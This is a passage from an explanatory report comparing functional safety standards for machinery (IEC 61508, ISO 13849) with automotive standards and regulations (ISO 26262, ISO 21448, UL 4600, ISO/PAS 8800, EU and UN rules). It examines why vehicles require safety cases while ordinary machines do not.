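IEC 61508 applies the same ideas to any industry and in greater depth. It also covers functions that are rarely needed, whereas ISO 13849 covers only those needed more than once a year. For these low-demand functions, the target is a probability of failure each time the function is needed. For all others, it is a frequency of failure per hour, as in ISO 13849.

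| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A relief valve that must cut the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150 may fail at most once in 150 demands. This is a failure probability of about 0.0067 per demand, which falls within the SIL 2 range.

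The table deliberately stops at SIL 4. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of part 1, explains that 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ represent what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems. IEC 62061, the machinery standard based on IEC 61508, stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suspects this is because operators interact with machines so much that it would be hard to keep human errors rare enough for SIL 4.

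IEC 61508 organises the work into a safety lifecycle that runs from the concept and hazard analysis, through the allocation of safety requirements, design, installation and validation, to decommissioning. Someone has to verify the results of each phase before others build on them. If a machine is modified while in service, the work returns to an earlier phase. For example, a factory that wants to run a press faster after five years has to look at the hazards again, because a stopping distance that was safe at the old speed may no longer be safe.

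### Techniques chosen by SIL

For software, IEC 61508 relies on tables of techniques, one for each development step, with a row for each technique and a column for each SIL. In the 2010 edition, an entry may be "highly recommended", "recommended", neutral or "not recommended". For example, restricting programmers to a safer subset of their language is rated neutral at SIL 1 and 2, and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique should record their reasons and agree them with the assessor. Adler and Klaes point out that developers have some freedom, because different combinations of techniques can satisfy the same SIL.

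A SIL applies to a whole safety function, but suppliers usually sell only part of one. A supplier can instead claim a systematic capability, from 1 to 4, for the part. This is a measure of confidence that the part is free enough of systematic faults for use at the corresponding SIL, provided that the buyer follows the part's safety manual. A "SIL 3 sensor" usually means a sensor with a systematic capability of 3.

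Here too, the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, as Adler and Klaes note. For software, SIL 3 therefore differs from SIL 2 in having a longer and stricter list of techniques, and nobody measures whether SIL 3 software fails ten times less often.

The introduction to IEC's 2025 draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft still allows a developer to claim the target failure measure for a safety function if the system meets all the requirements, but no measurement supports this rule.

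### Functional safety assessment and the third edition

IEC 61508 adds a check beyond validation, the functional safety assessment. The assessors may recommend accepting the system, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it.

Assessors must be more independent when the risk is higher. For the design phases, under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an independent person is enough at SIL 1, an independent person or department is required at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. Where there are two options, a novel or complex design, or a team that has never built anything similar, is a reason to choose the more independent one.

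A third edition of IEC 61508 will soon replace the 2010 edition, which remains in force until the new one is published. Voting on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's notice of the new edition (2026). Voting on part 2, which covers hardware, and part 5 closed the same day. The 61508 Association, a British industry body, expects publication in early 2027, according to its page *Standards Development*.

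Apart from clarifying how the standard applies to AI software, the new edition mostly tightens existing rules. Its main change to assessment is a new binding annex on independence. In the 2025 draft, the annex sets the minimum independence required of those who verify and validate the work along the way, as well as those who audit and assess it. The edition also has more detailed competence requirements and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the systematic capability that a part has achieved. For hardware, IEC lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. The new edition keeps the basic plan of deriving a level from the risk and prescribing measures for that level.

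### The argument behind the requirements

Neither standard sets out its reasoning as an argument, but one can reconstruct it. For a press or any other machine, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk assessment has found the hazards, and the specified safety functions would reduce the risks enough if they worked as specified.
2. The required PL or SIL is high enough for the risk.
3. Parts fail about as often as their data indicate, and the calculation combines these rates correctly, so random hardware failures are rare enough.
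4. The measures prescribed for that PL or SIL make dangerous systematic failures, including all software failures, rare enough too.
5. Validation and, under IEC 61508, independent assessment would reveal a system that falls short of its specification or of the standard.
6. People install, use and maintain the machine within its stated limits.

Therefore, the safety functions reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

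In the builder's file, the risk assessment and risk graph support the first two premises, the PFH calculation supports the third, and the validation record and assessor's report support the fifth. The instructions give some support for the sixth. The file contains no evidence for the fourth premise, that the prescribed measures are enough, and the builder relies on the standards committee for that.

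The committee bases its requirements mainly on practical experience. IEC's draft attributes the requirements on systematic faults to industry experience and judgement. The 2026 draft of ISO 13849-2 similarly bases its lists of safety principles, well-tried components and permissible fault exclusions on "experience and consensus" among safety standardisers. Adler and Klaes object that the standards give no metric for how effective software measures are, so nobody can check whether the measures for a given SIL achieve what they should.

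The objection is correct, but the experience still has value. Builders have put interlocks, relays and simple control programs into many machines, and if the usual measures regularly failed, the committees would probably have learned of it from accidents. This is decent evidence that ordinary guards work on ordinary presses. The evidence is weaker for designs that differ more from the machines it came from, and a camera that uses a trained model to detect people differs from them greatly.

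### Where the standards already require reasons

Builders do have to justify some of their decisions in writing. These are the main places:

| Standard and place | What the builder or supplier must justify |
|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1:2023, Annex A | Lowering the required PL by one level because the hazardous event is unlikely |
| ISO 13849-1:2023, 6.1.10.3 | Excluding a fault from consideration |
| ISO 13849-1:2023, Annex L | Omitting a strongly recommended measure against electromagnetic interference |
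| ISO 13849-2, 2026 draft, 4.1 and 4.2 | Deviating from the lists, or treating a safety principle as not applicable |
| IEC 61508-1, 2025 draft, 4.2 | Skipping requirements for a simple system with a dependable record in the field |
| IEC 61508-3, 2025 draft, Annex D.3 | Claims in the safety manual of a software element |

Almost all of these justifications concern departures from the standard. A builder must explain leaving out a recommended filter, but has nothing to explain if all the recommended measures are fitted, even if the press stands in an unusually harsh place. The exception is the safety manual, where IEC's 2025 draft of the software part has a section on justifying the supplier's claims, presumably because a buyer cannot look inside the product.

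ISO 13849-1:2023 has no clause on safety cases, and DGUV's section-by-section guide to it never mentions them. Clause 4.1 of the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 requires a demonstration that the system satisfies all the relevant requirements, and a note adds that this "can be done in the form of a safety case". Notes in IEC standards do not impose requirements, so a safety case would be optional even if the published edition keeps this wording.

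The note also describes a narrower document than the safety cases that British regulators ask for. It would have to show that the system meets the standard's requirements in its intended environment. For the press, the document could justify the choice of PL e, the PFH calculation and each fault exclusion, but still assume that meeting IEC 61508 makes the press safe enough.

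## What automotive standards and vehicle law require

ISO 26262, the car standard that requires a safety case, first appeared in 2011. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline volume of that edition, calls it an adaptation of IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The first edition covered series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, from 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

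### From hazard to integrity level

The work starts from an item, a system that performs some function of the vehicle, such as the airbags. Engineers list the ways it could malfunction and combine them with driving situations. They then rate each hazardous event on severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). The scales resemble the three questions in the ISO 13849 risk graph, except that controllability measures whether the driver or others could still prevent the harm.

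The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard gives a lookup table, but adding the three ratings produces the same answer. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

ISO's guideline gives the example of an airbag that inflates when there has been no crash. On a motorway this could kill someone (severity 3), people drive on motorways all the time (exposure 4), and few drivers could keep control with a bag in their face (controllability 3), so a team might well assign ASIL D. The safety goal is that the airbag does not inflate unless a crash requires it. In the functional safety concept, the team specifies what the system must do to achieve this goal, such as using a second, redundant function to check whether the car is in a collision. In the technical safety concept, the team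 specifies how the system will do this, here with two accelerometers pointing in different directions and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the bag inflates. The engineers then derive the hardware and software requirements from this concept.

Each step produces documents that ISO calls work products, such as the hazard analysis, the safety plan, the specifications and the test reports. A higher ASIL requires stricter measures, as a higher SIL does. Up to this point, the process would be mostly familiar to an engineer used to IEC 61508.

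### The safety case clause and the dispute over it

In the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the requirement for a safety case is in Part 2, clause 6.4.6, and applies to any item with at least one safety goal rated "ASIL (A), B, C or D". Brackets around a level turn the requirement into a recommendation for that level, so a safety case was mandatory from ASIL B upwards and only recommended at ASIL A. Under the same clause, the safety case "should progressively compile the work products" of the safety lifecycle.

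In February 2014, René Senden argued on a system safety mailing list that under ISO 26262, a company that has compiled all its work products has a safety case. On this reading, the standard prescribes a range of work products, the collection counts as the safety case, and nobody has to write a safety argument. The clause gives this reading some support, since compiling is the only activity it describes.

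Graydon (2014) disagreed in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*. Graydon accepted that the clause does not explicitly require a safety argument, but pointed out that Part 1 defines a safety case as an "argument that the safety requirements for an item are complete and satisfied", with work products as the evidence. Part 2 makes the definitions binding, so a team required to develop a safety case must develop an argument to conform. Graydon also quoted the guideline volume: "Above all, the safety case exists to communicate an argument."

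The definition is the stronger of these two points, and it is enough to make Graydon's reading of the 2011 text the better one. The guideline could not create a duty that Part 2 lacks, because ISO describes it as purely informative and gives the other parts precedence wherever they conflict with it.

The 2018 edition makes the other view even harder to support. It moved the requirement to clause 6.4.8 and says the purpose of the safety case is to provide the argument that the item achieves functional safety. Work products now support that argument. The definition of a safety case also changed, from an argument that the requirements are complete and satisfied to an argument that functional safety is achieved.

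Neither edition specifies how much argument is enough. A team could write one page stating that every requirement has a passed test, attach 2,000 pages of work products, and claim to conform. That page would hardly explain why the evidence is enough for the particular car and its use. Senden may therefore have described some companies' practice quite accurately, even if the standard requires more. Graydon also had some reservations about the standard, and conceded that the argument covers a single item rather than the safety of the whole vehicle.

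Someone other than the author must review the safety case before release for production, and the reviewer must be more independent at higher ASILs. At ASIL D, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release. ISO 26262 also requires a functional safety assessment, as IEC 61508 does. Both the reviewer and the assessor may work for the carmaker, so ISO 26262 alone does not require anyone outside the company to see the safety case.

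### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO's guideline explicitly excludes a system's nominal performance. For example, an emergency braking system might fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun even though the camera, software and brakes all work as designed. There is then no malfunction to analyse. The cause is a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in specification or performance that leads to harm without a malfunction.

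Carmakers wrote a second standard for such cases, ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Design changes can address the known hazardous scenarios. To find the unknown ones, developers have to drive, simulate and search until they have grounds to believe few remain.

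Under ISO 21448, the developer claims that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse meets an acceptance criterion, which the developer must choose and justify. The standard does not require a separate document called a safety case, but it requires an evaluation of whether the evidence supports release, which the developer's own organisation can carry out. This judgement is more open-ended than checking an airbag's firing circuit against its specification, because there may be scenarios that nobody has thought of.

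UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. The American standards body UL first published it in 2020, and the third edition dates from 2023. It applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including perception, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. A developer who considers a topic irrelevant generally has to explain why. The standard does not set braking distances or detection rates.

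UL 4600 requires the developer to claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its intended use and to support the claim with a structured argument and evidence. The developer must also specify safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation to test whether the claims still hold. After the developer checks the case, an independent assessor checks that it covers the required topics and is coherent. This review makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but a conforming case can still rest on a poor acceptance criterion, because the standard leaves that choice to the developer.

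### An argument for a trained detector

ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument for the AI system, which forms part of the argument for the vehicle.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera-based detector for stop signs. An analysis of the whole vehicle first determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it is likely to meet gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car does not depend on a single image. Taking into account the frame rate, the number of detections that the car needs before it reacts,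 its top speed and its worst-case braking, the engineers arrive at three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it must avoid reporting one, apparently in more than 99% of frames, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

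The first requirement shows why numbers alone are not enough. If misses in different frames were independent, the detector would miss the same sign in ten consecutive frames about once in ten trillion attempts. But successive frames show almost the same picture, so whatever hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. A detector that always missed the same one of twenty signs and found the rest in every frame would also score 95%. Someone has to give reasons for believing that the misses do not cluster like this.

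According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that the detailed requirements for the AI system are enough to achieve the safety requirements set for it at the vehicle level. They must also justify that the chosen AI technology can meet those requirements, and argue that their design and development measures work. If a detector meets a requirement only in some conditions, such as daylight, they must report this to the vehicle team, which can then add another safeguard or restrict where the car drives. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware failures and ordinary software faults.

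The stop-sign detector's developers have to justify much more themselves than the airbag's developers do. The people who review the vehicle's safety case will in effect review the detector developers' argument too, and they need to know something about training data to do it well.

### European type-approval

These four documents are voluntary in themselves, but European Union law requires a manufacturer to obtain type-approval before selling a new type of vehicle. A national authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the type and decides whether it meets the legal requirements.

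The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the central text for driverless vehicles. It covers only fully automated passenger and goods vehicles that operate within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points, or park themselves (automated valet parking).

The regulation requires a "safety concept", which it defines as a description of the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk both when something has failed and when nothing has. The second half of that definition covers the same ground as ISO 21448, and the regulation gives missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight as examples. Although the definition requires only a description, the authority must also carry out spot checks to establish that the "argumentation" supporting the safety concept is "understandable and logical", and that the manufacturer has implemented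 it in the vehicle. The manufacturer therefore has a legal duty to produce a safety argument with evidence, which amounts to a safety case, although the regulation does not use that term.

Unreasonable risk means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would drive about 5.5 million hours a year, which at that rate would mean about one death every 22 months. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Few manufacturers could drive that much before a first approval, so the authority has to judge the manufacturer's reasoning as well as its results.

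The authority must still conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace. The regulation also includes fixed requirements. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction that the vehicle remains under safe control. The most sensitive analyses stay at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect them.

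The regulation does not require manufacturers to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, but it does require the people who assess the safety concept to be competent in ISO 26262:2018 and the preliminary version of ISO 21448. Assessors will therefore know these standards even if the manufacturer has not followed them. Manufacturers also need a certificate for their safety management system, valid for at most three years. They remain responsible for safety after approval, and must report critical incidents without delay and show every year that the vehicles perform as expected from the original assessment.

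Until recently, manufacturers could use these rules only within a small-series scheme, limited to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, prepares for the removal of this limit for valet parking and sets additional requirements for that use. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that are in its path or move into it. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind bends, on ramps and in parking spaces. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer's reasons for its choice matter as much as the test result, because a dummy of a standing child would be a poor choice where toddlers might crawl.

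Like the driverless forklift, a self-parking car moves slowly through a confined space and has to stop for people. An authority examines the safety argument for the car's detector before anyone can sell the car. These rules do not apply to the forklift because it is not a road vehicle.

### The UN regulation of 2026

The United Nations now includes the safety case by name in its vehicle regulations. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with largely parallel content, because countries belong to two different treaties.

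UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers (categories M1 to M3, N1 to N3, L6 and L7). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, Canada and China. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into domestic law. Even if the United States did so, the review would work differently there, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval from an authority.

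Both texts require a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, the overall claim is that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The system must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also explain how they selected test scenarios to cover the situations the system will foreseeably meet (paragraph 7.3.2.14 of Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*).

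The balance has shifted from testing towards argument since the EU's regulation of 2022. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, says manufacturers must still combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because no single method is sufficient.

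Judging whether 300 claims and their evidence show that a vehicle is safe takes a reviewer far more discretion than measuring whether a car stopped before a dummy. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the support for each claim and the quality of each piece of evidence, but only as a starting point for assessing the credibility of the whole case. The method is meant mainly for a developer's internal decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, official guidance on the UN texts, including their safety case provisions, was still in draft in mid-2026, with a revised version due at a UN working party's September session. Until that guidance is final, two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same case.

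UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. That looks too early for Regulation No. 185, because members of the 1958 Agreement have six months to object to a new regulation. It will probably enter into force around the turn of the year.

### National rules: the example of China

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 automation, in which a person must be ready to take over, or Level 4, in which nobody has to. It requires, for example, that a Level 3 system carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk if the person at the wheel fails to take over.

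That rule governs how the vehicle behaves, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with test results and no explicit argument. It is unclear whether the Chinese standard also requires manufacturers to submit a safety case. China's support for the UN texts does not by itself create that requirement in China.

| Document | Year | Is a safety case required? | Who reviews it? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
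| ISO 26262 | 2011, revised 2018 | Yes; in 2011 only recommended at ASIL A | Reviewers and assessors whose independence rises with the ASIL, possibly in-house | Only through law or contract |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Not by name, but the developer must justify that the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer's own organisation | Only through law or contract |
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | Yes, for the whole product | The developer, then an independent assessor | Only through law or contract |
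| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Yes, as an assurance argument for the AI system | In effect, the reviewers of the vehicle's safety case | Only through law or contract |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | 2022, amended 2026 | In substance, for fully automated vehicles in three uses | Type-approval authority or its technical service | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | 2026 | Yes, for vehicles with automated driving systems | Type-approval authority | Yes, in countries that apply it, once in force |
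| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | 2026 | Yes, for vehicles with automated driving systems | Depends on national law | Only once a country adopts it into domestic law |
| GB 44721 (China) | 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for new types from July 2027 |

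## Why vehicles need a safety case and machines do not

The committees behind ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 do not seem to have recorded why they left out the safety case, so any explanation is an inference. The reasons other industries adopted it are better documented. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found that regulators, major accidents and economic upheaval had driven adoption. Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents played no part. People found it plausible that writing the reasoning down is better than leaving it implicit, and acted on that.

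Several traits of machines might still explain the difference. To test each one, we can look for industries that have the trait but require a safety case, or that lack it and don't require one.

### Risk, complexity and AI

In 2022, Adler and Klaes observed that mining, agriculture and manufacturing almost completely neglected assurance cases in practice and in standards, although researchers had studied their use in these industries. They suggested that this "might be" because machines are generally less dangerous and less complex, and need AI less in their safety functions. They took these points from a NASA report on certification problems that assurance cases can help with, so the points describe where a safety case would be useful and are not evidence of any committee's reasoning.

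Risk alone does not seem to explain why some products need a safety case and others do not. It fits the contrast between a press, which injures one operator at a time, and an oil platform such as Piper Alpha, where 167 people were killed in a night. But a car's airbag also threatens only a few people at a time, and ISO 26262 has required a safety case since 2011 for items rated well below its top level. The press interlock needs the highest performance level but no safety case. The total risk from cars could still be larger, because a carmaker repeats a design fault in a million cars. Airliners are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on risk. A crash can kill hundreds, yet Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require a safety case, and that aviation's accident rates are extremely low.

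Complexity does not explain the difference either. Airliners are far more complex than presses, yet they do not need a safety case, while some fairly simple railway equipment does. CENELEC's *SIST EN 50129:2003* (2003), the European standard for electronic signalling systems, requires a safety case for single items of equipment as well as complete systems, so the supplier of a simple trackside sensor may have to write one.

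AI cannot be the original reason, because the safety case was already in clause 5.1 of that 2003 standard, which replaced a provisional version from 1998. The railways have had safety cases for decades but have not known what to put in one for a trained detector. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that the current railway software standard mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it, and they look to the car and aviation industries for help. AI is a better explanation for the newest documents, such as UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, which were written with automated driving in mind.

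### Machines can usually stop

In the Automotive IQ interview *Simplifying Functional Safety for Non-Road Vehicles*, Thomas Kramer-Wolf, a standards specialist at Pilz, compares a refuse lorry with a car. If the lorry's collecting gear detects a fault, it can stop collecting, and everyone is safe. A car that detects a steering fault in a bend cannot simply brake to a halt, so its designers have to work out which of several bad options is the least dangerous in each situation.

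The builder of a press has to show that faults lead to a stop and that stopping hurts nobody. A car's designers have more to argue, because they have to defend a judgement about whether stopping is safe on bends, on motorways and with traffic following.

Being able to stop easily makes a safety case shorter, but it does not determine whether one is required. CENELEC's 2003 standard defines a fail-safe product as one that enters or stays in a safe state when it fails, which in railway signalling usually means a red light and a stationary train. The supplier still has to write a safety case. Many chemical plants also have a fairly safe state, with the process shut down, and their operators may still have to submit a safety report to the regulator. An airliner has no such state in flight, yet its manufacturer does not have to write a safety case.

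### A legal answer to "is it safe enough?"

European law presumes conformity for machines built to harmonised standards. Kramer-Wolf calls this a big relief, because it makes the builder harder to sue. In other jurisdictions, he says, a company has to prove after an accident that it did everything right. Adler and Klaes add that working through a checklist can be faster and cheaper than writing an assurance case because it takes less reasoning. A builder who can get legal protection from the checklist has little reason to also write an assurance case.

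That explains the builders' behaviour, but not why the committee left the safety case out of the checklist. The railway standard EN 50129 shows that the committee could have included it. CENELEC wrote that standard under a mandate from the European Commission, in support of a railway directive, and harmonised machinery standards get their legal effect through the same kind of arrangement. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), a new edition that passed its final vote in March, supports the current railway directive and devotes a clause to the structure and content of the safety case. EU technical rules make the standard compulsory for changes to the European Train Control System, according to *Safety Management*, a guide by the consultancy Ricardo.

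EN 50129 also suggests that a safety case can fit within the IEC 61508 approach. CENELEC describes its set of signalling standards as the "railway sector equivalent" of EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The 2024 draft of the new edition of EN 50129 has safety integrity levels and tables of techniques, much as IEC 61508 does, and also requires the supplier to produce a safety case. It defines a safety case fairly narrowly, as a "documented demonstration" that the product complies with its specified safety requirements. The safety case in the draft of IEC 61508-1 is similar but optional.

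CENELEC gives part of the reason why the railways require a safety case in the 2003 edition of its standard. Until then there had been only differing national recommendations, and the railways wanted "cross-acceptance", meaning that once one country's authority had accepted a product, others could accept it without assessing it again. We can reasonably infer that this works much better if the other authorities receive the reasons for the first acceptance along with the product.

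### Small builders and large carmakers

Few machine builders employ a functional safety expert. Kramer-Wolf explains that studying the standards is worthwhile for someone who does it all year, but not for a company that designs one safety function a year. Such a company buys certified parts (Pilz sells them) and combines four or five of them instead of designing a circuit from 200 chips and resistors. It doesn't need to ask how the supplier earned the certificate. ISO 26262, by contrast, is written for a large manufacturer with large teams, and Kramer-Wolf doubts that a small machine builder could meet its management requirements.

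Carmakers also have more control over the finished product. According to the Association for Advancing Automation, they allow few changes after production, whereas integrators often combine machines from several suppliers into a one-off installation. American carmakers usually keep the safety case in-house, but it must withstand scrutiny from regulators and courts if something goes wrong. Cars may have safety cases because one large company designs the whole product and is accountable for it.

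Liability does not explain the difference well, because machine builders carry it too. Kramer-Wolf notes that a builder who buys in a part is responsible for it unless a special contract provides otherwise, and small companies rarely manage to negotiate one. The concentration of an industry in a few large companies explains the difference even less well. Airliner manufacturing is concentrated in this way but does not use safety cases, while British railways adopted them after control had been divided. Sujan and colleagues describe the 1994 regulations as a response to privatisation, which had split one railway among many companies. The company in charge of the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases, which obliged them to share information that had previously stayed within one organisation.

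Machine builders probably haven't asked for a safety case because they are small, and a committee might hesitate to impose one for the same reason. Their size need not rule it out, though. EN 50129 distinguishes generic safety cases, which cover a product or a class of applications, from specific ones, which cover a particular installation, and it allows one safety case to depend on another. In machinery, a component supplier could likewise write most of the safety case once, and the builder would add the part about its own machine.

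### British goals and continental rules

Safety cases are often associated with goal-based regulation. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, by Penny, Eaton and colleagues, uses the example of a cliff to show how goal-based rules differ from prescriptive ones. A goal-based rule requires that people be prevented from falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. Under the goal-based rule, anyone who chooses a different barrier has to explain why it is adequate, and that explanation is the beginning of a safety case.

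The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 moved Britain towards regulation that sets safety goals. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, another consultancy's account, traces the modern safety case regime to the Act's principle that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it, although the Act itself requires no safety case. On this explanation, machinery standards do not require a safety case because they owe more to a continental European habit of prescribing specific safeguards.

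History partly supports this. Most of the early safety case regimes were British, and Kramer-Wolf credits Germany's accident insurers, who both insure companies and supervise them, with much of Europe's groundwork in machine safety. But the contrast is too simple. Britain's licensing law for reactors and its detailed rules for power presses both date from 1965, and only the reactor law led to safety cases. European machinery law mostly sets goals. Adler and Klaes note that the Machinery Directive requires only that a software fault should not lead to a hazardous situation, and leaves the detail to standards.

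Safety case regimes can also be prescriptive. A participant in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, objects that English law specifies exactly what a safety case must contain in certain industries, with different requirements for railways and oil rigs.

### Someone who can say no

The cases are easier to compare side by side. The middle columns are simplified.

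| System | Can it usually stop safely? | Who has to accept it? | Safety case required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary press | Yes | Usually only the manufacturer | No |
| Railway signalling | Yes | A railway or safety authority, after independent assessment | Yes, by EN 50129 |
| Offshore platform | Often | The regulator | Yes, by law |
| Large chemical plant | Often | The regulator | Yes, by law, as a safety report |
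| Airliner | Not in flight | The aviation authority | No |
| Car under ISO 26262 | Not always | An independent reviewer, possibly in-house | Yes, from ASIL B |

Someone other than the author has to read a safety case and can reject it. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and Lamé, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a regulator either grants the organisation a licence to operate or asks for more work. ISO's guideline to ISO 26262, quoted by Graydon, calls the safety case a device for communicating ideas and information, "usually to a third party". By contrast, the builder of an ordinary press assesses its own machine, declares that it conforms and sells it, without anyone else having to review and accept the assessment.

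IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for chemical plants, does not require a safety case. Britain's major-hazard regulations require a safety report, but only from sites that store enough dangerous material. Two plants could therefore install identical shutdown systems to IEC 61511, and only one of them might have to submit a report to the regulator.

Having someone to read a safety case is not enough to make one required, since airliners do not have them. The aviation authority examines airliners closely, but against detailed requirements that have worked very well. It seems that somebody also has to doubt whether following the existing rules is sufficient. Offshore, that doubt came from the Piper Alpha disaster. On the railways, Sujan and colleagues name the King's Cross fire of 1987, the Clapham derailment of 1988 and privatisation. These events are on record, but the explanation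 for ordinary machinery is an inference: it lacks a safety case because it has had neither a reader nor a comparable shock. This explanation fits the cases better than any single trait of machines does.

Cars fit this pattern least well, because ISO 26262 accepts a reviewer from inside the company and no single disaster led to its safety case clause the way Piper Alpha led to the offshore rules. Carmakers may have wanted a way to check the work of their many suppliers, or a document to show a court, but this is a guess.

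### Farm, mining and port machinery

Off-road machines are treated partly as vehicles and partly as machines. Kramer-Wolf's refuse lorry is legally a vehicle while it drives and a machine once it stops to collect, even though the company, the country and the size of the risk stay the same. A street sweeper has to be both at once. Builders have to argue about which rules apply to each function.

ISO 25119 covers the control systems of tractors and farm machines, and builders can also apply it to street sweepers (ISO, 2023). It borrows a good deal from the car industry. Like the car standard ISO 26262, it prescribes a functional and a technical safety concept, according to *ISO 25119*, a guide by the software tool vendor Verifysoft. DIN's contents list for one part includes a binding annex on using systems built to IEC 61508, ISO 13849 or ISO 26262. The same part includes a worked risk analysis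 of a forage harvester, and one of the two faults it examines is an unintended stop, so the committee evidently does not assume that stopping is harmless.

None of this requires manufacturers to write a safety case. Some may be writing them anyway, since HORIBA MIRA's *Functional Safety for Agricultural and Off-Highway Machinery* lists the safety case as the last step of the company's consulting work on ISO 25119 and on ISO 19014, the corresponding standard for earth-moving machines. This is only weak evidence of demand, because the company is selling the service.

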